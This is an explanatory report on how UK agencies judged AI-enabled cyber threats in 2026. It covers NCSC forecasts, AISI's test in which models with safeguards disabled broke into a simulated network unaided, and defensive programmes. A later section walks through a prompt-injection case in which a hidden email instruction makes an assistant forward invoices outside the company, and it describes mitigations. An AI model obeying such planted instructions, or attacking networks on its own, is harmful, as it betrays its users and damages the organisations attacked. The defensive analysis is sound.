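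But the evidence for the rise is limited. The Record's account contains no figure, and three weeks earlier Martin had written that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Martin (2026) had reported much the same in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The statements are compatible if existing attackers switched to AI tools without attacking much more often overall. Also, some of the weaknesses in the November post, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, are mistakes in how organisations set up their systems. Attacks on these can increase without any change in how quickly attackers use newly disclosed flaws.

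The NCSC's annual counts do not show AI making attacks more frequent or intense, but they end in August 2026, before the reported rise. In the year to that month, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, 6% more than the year before, according to Constantin. Incidents that needed its support fell from 429 to 337, and nationally significant ones fell from 204 to 80. The figure of 80 seems inconsistent with the rate Horne gave in April, about four a week, or roughly 200 a year. The NCSC may have changed what it counts, so for now the drop is weak evidence that the threat has eased.

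### The Zero Energy test

Later evidence challenges the 2025 judgement about full automation more than any of the others. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help.

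Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI planted no weak route for the models to find, and security experts reviewed the network for weaknesses beforehand. The times and costs below are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

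| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI found that both successful models did original security research by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its simulations before. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

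Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse such work. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not describe the public versions. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were monitoring it or responding to attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

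The setup error matters most for the forecast because an end-to-end attack includes getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two stages separately next time. The models clearly did work their way through a hardened network. In January 2024, the NCSC's analysts had expected AI to help least with that part of an attack, but their forecast covered only two years and had expired before any of these results.

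The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These break-ins were less advanced than the Zero Energy attack, which took place in a simulation.

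### Was "unlikely to 2027" wrong?

Whether the forecast has held depends partly on what the analysts meant when they wrote that "the development" of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was unlikely. The phrase could refer to the capability or to attackers using it. If they meant the capability, the forecast has nearly failed, and only the head start and the absence of defenders leave room for doubt. If they meant attacks on real victims, it has held so far. The NCSC's November report describes agents that automate much of an attack, but they target familiar weaknesses and are noisy enough for defenders to notice easily.

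The deadline is also vague, since "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year, or May 2027, two years after publication. Events with a probability of 25% to 35% should happen fairly often, so even a clear case would not prove that the analysts had judged badly. They gave no probability when they wrote that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", so that claim is easier to challenge with a case like Zero Energy, in which no human guided the models.

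The judgement that only highly capable states could harness AI's full potential in advanced operations is also now in doubt. The analysts thought such operations required large investment, good training data and expertise. The median cost per success was $168, so money is no longer much of an obstacle, and the models supplied most of the expertise. The main barrier now is getting a model of this quality without its safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, and offers a less restricted version only to vetted security users. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

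The warning of technical surprise has proved the most accurate. AISI had designed the test to be hard, but the result still surprised it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### The NCSC's reply

The NCSC responded on the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Haigh called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". He thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the NCSC's standards. The post is an official's advice rather than a formal assessment, and "possible" is not a term on the yardstick. Haigh added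 that such attacks would probably be detectable, although this helps only organisations that monitor their networks.

Haigh advised removing systems from the internet where possible and patching the rest within hours instead of days. He also thought any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That would include the NCSC's own May 2025 forecast, which the agency's analysts had just replaced.

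Haigh expected similar capability to reach open models, which anyone can download and run, in 2027. AISI's work suggests that open models trail the leading models by four to six months. If that gap holds, they would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and May 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, so attackers would then normally work without safeguards, which was one of the test's most artificial conditions.

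### Judgements nobody can score yet

The digital divide is the hardest of the 2025 judgements to test, though the analysts were almost certain of it. A test would require a count of how many systems keep pace with AI-enabled threats, which the NCSC has not published. The agency wrote in November 2026 that even state-linked hackers often used flaws for which patches already existed. This shows that many systems are behind, but many were behind before AI too, so it is weak evidence that the divide is growing.

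The forecast that attackers would exploit new flaws sooner has a similar problem. Haigh's advice to patch within hours suggests that the NCSC believes it has come true, but testing it would require comparing the time between disclosure and first attack in 2025 with the time now. The judgement that finding flaws would be AI's most important contribution has better support. ABC News reported that governments and companies rushed to install updates in late October 2026, after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. In that case, though, people used AI to find the flaws so that they could fix them.

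To test the forecast about critical systems, somebody would have to establish whether defences had lagged and whether that lag had made the systems more vulnerable. A successful attack on a power company would not settle either point, because such companies were already vulnerable. The 2028 forecasts have more than a year to run. The one about ransomware will probably be the easiest to confirm, provided that the victim or the NCSC discloses how the attackers used AI.

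## Horne's response to frontier AI in 2026

While the NCSC's analysts estimated how AI would change cyber attacks, Horne argued that AI was dangerous mainly because it exposed weaknesses that organisations and software makers had tolerated for years.

Horne developed the argument after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and did not release it to the public. According to *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026), most informed observers thought this was partly marketing and partly responsible behaviour. Anthropic shared the model with selected companies and organisations, including AISI, which confirmed the company's assessment.

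Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned of systemic cyber risks, and the following week the government sent business leaders an open letter, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. Ministers wanted companies to plan for rapid progress in AI models over the next year, but their advice was the same as before.

### "Warning shots" in April

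Horne called models such as Mythos "warning shots" in an interview for Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026), published on 22 April, the day of his CYBERUK speech. He wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency". But he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". He expected them to expose unpatched systems, poor code sold by technology companies, and equipment too old to patch.

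This reasoning depends on what counts as a new attack. Alexander Babuta, who directs a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, said Mythos Preview could find and exploit undiscovered vulnerabilities in real systems on its own, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. The system's owner does not know about such a flaw and has no patch for it, though the flaw may be of a familiar type and the attack may follow a well-known method.

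Old attack methods can also cause damage on a national scale. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Whether AI threatens national security therefore depends more on how many attacks it lets people carry out, and against how many targets, than on whether those attacks are new.

In his CYBERUK speech, Horne said frontier AI was "rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026). He also said AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence", provided defenders "embrace it, secure it and shape it".

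### What changed by November

Horne launched the Annual Review 2026 on 3 November. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) began with a woman running for a Tube train, whose life goes one of two ways depending on whether she catches it. Horne's warning was much stronger than in April. Martin reported that he saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. The phrase resembles "realistic possibility" but is not on the probability yardstick, so it has no numerical range.

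His diagnosis, however, had hardly changed. He said AI had still not "invented new ways to attack us", but attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a once unimaginable scale. In April he had treated the lack of new attacks as a reason not to call AI a national security threat, whereas in November he expected a record rise in incidents without any new kind of attack. He gave far more weight to scale in November, though the two statements do not strictly conflict, since the first was only about the present.

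By 10 June, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use with additional safeguards, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). For about two months before that, only selected organisations had been able to use a model of this class.

The same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote. By November, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate. Horne said that large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand the month before. Five months after the alert, Martin reported good evidence that people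 were finding flaws faster, but not that attackers were using more of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

The NCSC's annual counts should eventually help to test Horne's warning. Nationally significant incidents rose by 115 between the 2024 and 2025 Reviews. The latest count is 80, so a larger rise would require at least 196 in the year to August 2027. But Horne spoke only of "cyber incidents", so a surge in minor ones would also fit his warning.

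Horne was also harsher about the causes in November. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, meaning that organisations had run systems after their makers stopped supporting them and put off upgrades to save money. He warned executives that they might one day have to explain to shareholders and customers why shops had no food or the lights were off.

### Does good basic security still work?

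In both months, Horne largely recommended what the NCSC had always advised. The agency makes a fairly modest claim for that advice in the Review. According to the NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), the fundamentals are still the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks we see today". Commodity attacks use widely available tools against anyone with a weakness those tools can exploit. The claim does not cover every commodity attack, or a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular victim.

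Zero-days are the clearest limit to basic security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances*, Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, said AI was making zero-day attacks more common for businesses of every size. He still considered constant monitoring and correct configuration among the easiest ways to remain a hard target. Basic security also limits what an intruder can do after getting in. If a company separates its payroll system from its public website, an attacker who exploits a zero-day in the website does not immediately gain access to the payroll. AISI's December test somewhat weakens the case for this defence, since the models worked their way through a hardened network, although no staff were there to stop them.

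It is unclear how often attackers already use AI to find zero-days. Ingham (2026) reports in *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology* that Horne told the BBC in December that hackers were using AI to uncover previously unknown flaws. Less than two weeks earlier, his officials had written that the AI-assisted attacks they were seeing used no new weaknesses. Horne may have had newer or secret information, or Ingham may have paraphrased him loosely.

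Old equipment that can no longer be patched is a different problem. Its owner can replace it or cut it off from other networks. Horne has moved towards replacement. He told the BBC that any large organisation without a technology renewal programme reporting to its board should have one "by Monday lunch". A board can set up such a programme quickly, but replacing the control systems of a factory or a water company takes years, and the old machines need isolation and monitoring until then. Few companies would list refrigeration systems among the computers they need to defend, but Horne said in the same interview that the NCSC had worked through the night to warn British companies after an attack on refrigeration systems used by businesses across Europe.

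In April Horne said the NCSC used to talk about applying critical patches in days, and "that's coming down to minutes". Nobody can test a patch properly in minutes, and a faulty one can bring down the system it protects. Suppose one patch in 200 does this and a day of testing would catch it. If an unpatched system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a break-in during that day, testing is worthwhile when an outage would do more than a fifth as much harm as a break-in. If AI raises the chance to 1 in 100, the outage would have to do more than twice as much harm as the break-in. Under these assumptions, Horne is right that faster attacks favour faster patching, but a hospital or a power station may still have good reason to test first.

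Many organisations are far from facing this choice. Anthony Young, chief executive of the security company Bridewell, told Infosecurity Magazine that most still struggle to put basic controls in place and that security budgets are under unusual pressure. The government's autumn 2026 budget included a plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Such liability would address Horne's complaint about poor code more directly than his appeals to boards do.

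### Who gains more from AI?

The NCSC wrote in the Annual Review 2026 that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders control the systems under attack. They can install sensors, change the systems and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to work in an environment someone else designed. The agency added that the advantage was "not a given" and would require clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

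Six weeks earlier, David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had sounded much less confident. He argued in a post on 21 September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", as Martin reported. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious program contacts its operator. It can therefore try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that work. Defence often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

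Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business from operating. Chismon joked that board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that caused the same outage, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He wrote that a human must therefore weigh each action and answer for it.

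The two positions are compatible because the Review describes an advantage that defenders could have, while Chismon describes what they can safely do with AI now. They disagree most about the defender's power to change a system, which the Review presents as a strength. Chismon's examples show that every change carries a risk. His argument is weaker for finding flaws, because a defender who uses AI for this can check whether an exploit works, just as an attacker can. It is harder to judge whether a fix will break something else.

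Record numbers of patches do not show that defenders are winning, partly because a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers. A software maker that finds a flaw before attackers do gains an advantage, and so do customers who install the patch immediately. Customers who wait are worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

According to a RUSI commentary, if attackers and defenders had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would move to areas where people still add something to AI, such as niche skills, operations that combine cyber and physical action, and the use of insiders. Hostile states have more of these resources than most companies do, so parity in tools is less favourable to defenders than it sounds.

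Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise intelligence for human analysts. His post gives five criteria for judging whether to automate an action: its reach, its impact, the importance of the system, how predictable the result is and whether someone can reverse it. Blocking a suspicious file on one laptop would score well, but rewriting a power company's firewall rules would not. He thought making autonomous defence safe enough was still an unsolved problem, and told organisations not to wait for a solution.

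### DROMOS, NERV and Cyber Shield

The government is nevertheless building its own AI defences. In April, security minister Dan Jarvis asked frontier AI companies to help develop them, according to techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse* (2026).

The first results come from Project DROMOS, in which officials use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. They planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to the Review. Some of these may be false alarms, and the result does not include how many the government has confirmed or fixed.

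The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre is supposed to extend this kind of search to critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Its task is harder than DROMOS's because the government can order its own departments to fix flaws, while the NCSC can only advise private companies. The centre will not make Britain much safer if it finds flaws faster than their owners can fix them.

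Cyber Shield is the most ambitious of the three. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", tasks carried out by AI agents. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents that work inside organisations across the country. The government has allocated £60 million to a first phase that will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. In September, Martin had described a wider aim that also included finding and fixing weaknesses.

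Starting with detection fits Chismon's advice, since an agent that only raises an alarm cannot break anything. Blocking is riskier, because an agent that mistakes a payroll run for data theft could stop staff from being paid. The NCSC planned to publish a research agenda on AI for cyber defence to work on such problems. Galbraith (2026) argued in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of NERV and Cyber Shield would depend on execution as well as technology.

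### Securing AI systems themselves

In its May 2025 forecast, the NCSC said that every AI system an organisation installs is also a new target for attackers. It expected companies to connect AI models to their data and to operational technology, and judged that this would almost certainly give attackers more opportunities by 2027.

One of the main dangers is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes an AI system follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its email, and an attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of new messages, the assistant reads the hidden instruction and may obey it.

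In December 2025 the NCSC compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of text, with no such separation, and predicts what should come next. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but cannot guarantee that it won't. The NCSC therefore warned that developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

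Filters have the same limitation. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker sends 500 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The NCSC advises limiting the damage by giving a system that reads untrusted text as few powers as possible, using ordinary software to enforce the limits, and monitoring what the system does. In the example, the company could let the assistant read messages but not send them. The same advice should apply to Cyber Shield, since agents that look for intruders will have to read files and logs that intruders can write to.

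The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Among other things, developers should assess threats, check their suppliers, test the system before release and keep monitoring it. ETSI, a European standards organisation, then turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. EN 304 223 is most likely the "newly published international standard for AI security" that, according to techUK, Horne presented as a global benchmark in his CYBERUK speech. Buyers can use the standard to set specific requirements for suppliers, but a system that meets it can still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

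In a talk at the RSAC Conference in March 2026, Horne described "vibe coding" as a disruptive opportunity to make software more secure. In vibe coding, a person explains in ordinary language what a program should do and an AI model writes it. This could plausibly improve security because a company that trains its coding model to avoid a common mistake improves the code of everyone who uses the model. But a mistake the model does make also spreads to many programs, and people who cannot read code are unlikely to notice it.

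### Misuse and human control

Horne's public remarks about AI concern people who misuse it, AI systems that attackers can exploit and the use of AI for defence. He expected cyber security to eventually include robots, autonomous systems and technology inside human bodies, according to UKTN's *UK faces perfect storm for cybersecurity, says cyber chief* (2026). But he does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI systems escaping human control, which is a different problem from prompt injection, where a human attacker gives the instructions.

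Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the UK's foreign intelligence service, went further on 5 December 2026, warning that the dangers of AI were real and could lead to widespread cyber disruption, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She said Britain's spies were monitoring "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and called for independent tests of AI models before their public release, as Ingham reported. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, resisted making such tests a legal requirement because he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models if it imposed restrictions alone.

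Horne sounded calmer in his BBC interview. He expected a "bumpy" period with some incidents but thought the country could get through it. He advised the public to update their phones, use two-step verification and back up their data. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people consider a second bank account in case of disruption, Horne said he did not have one.
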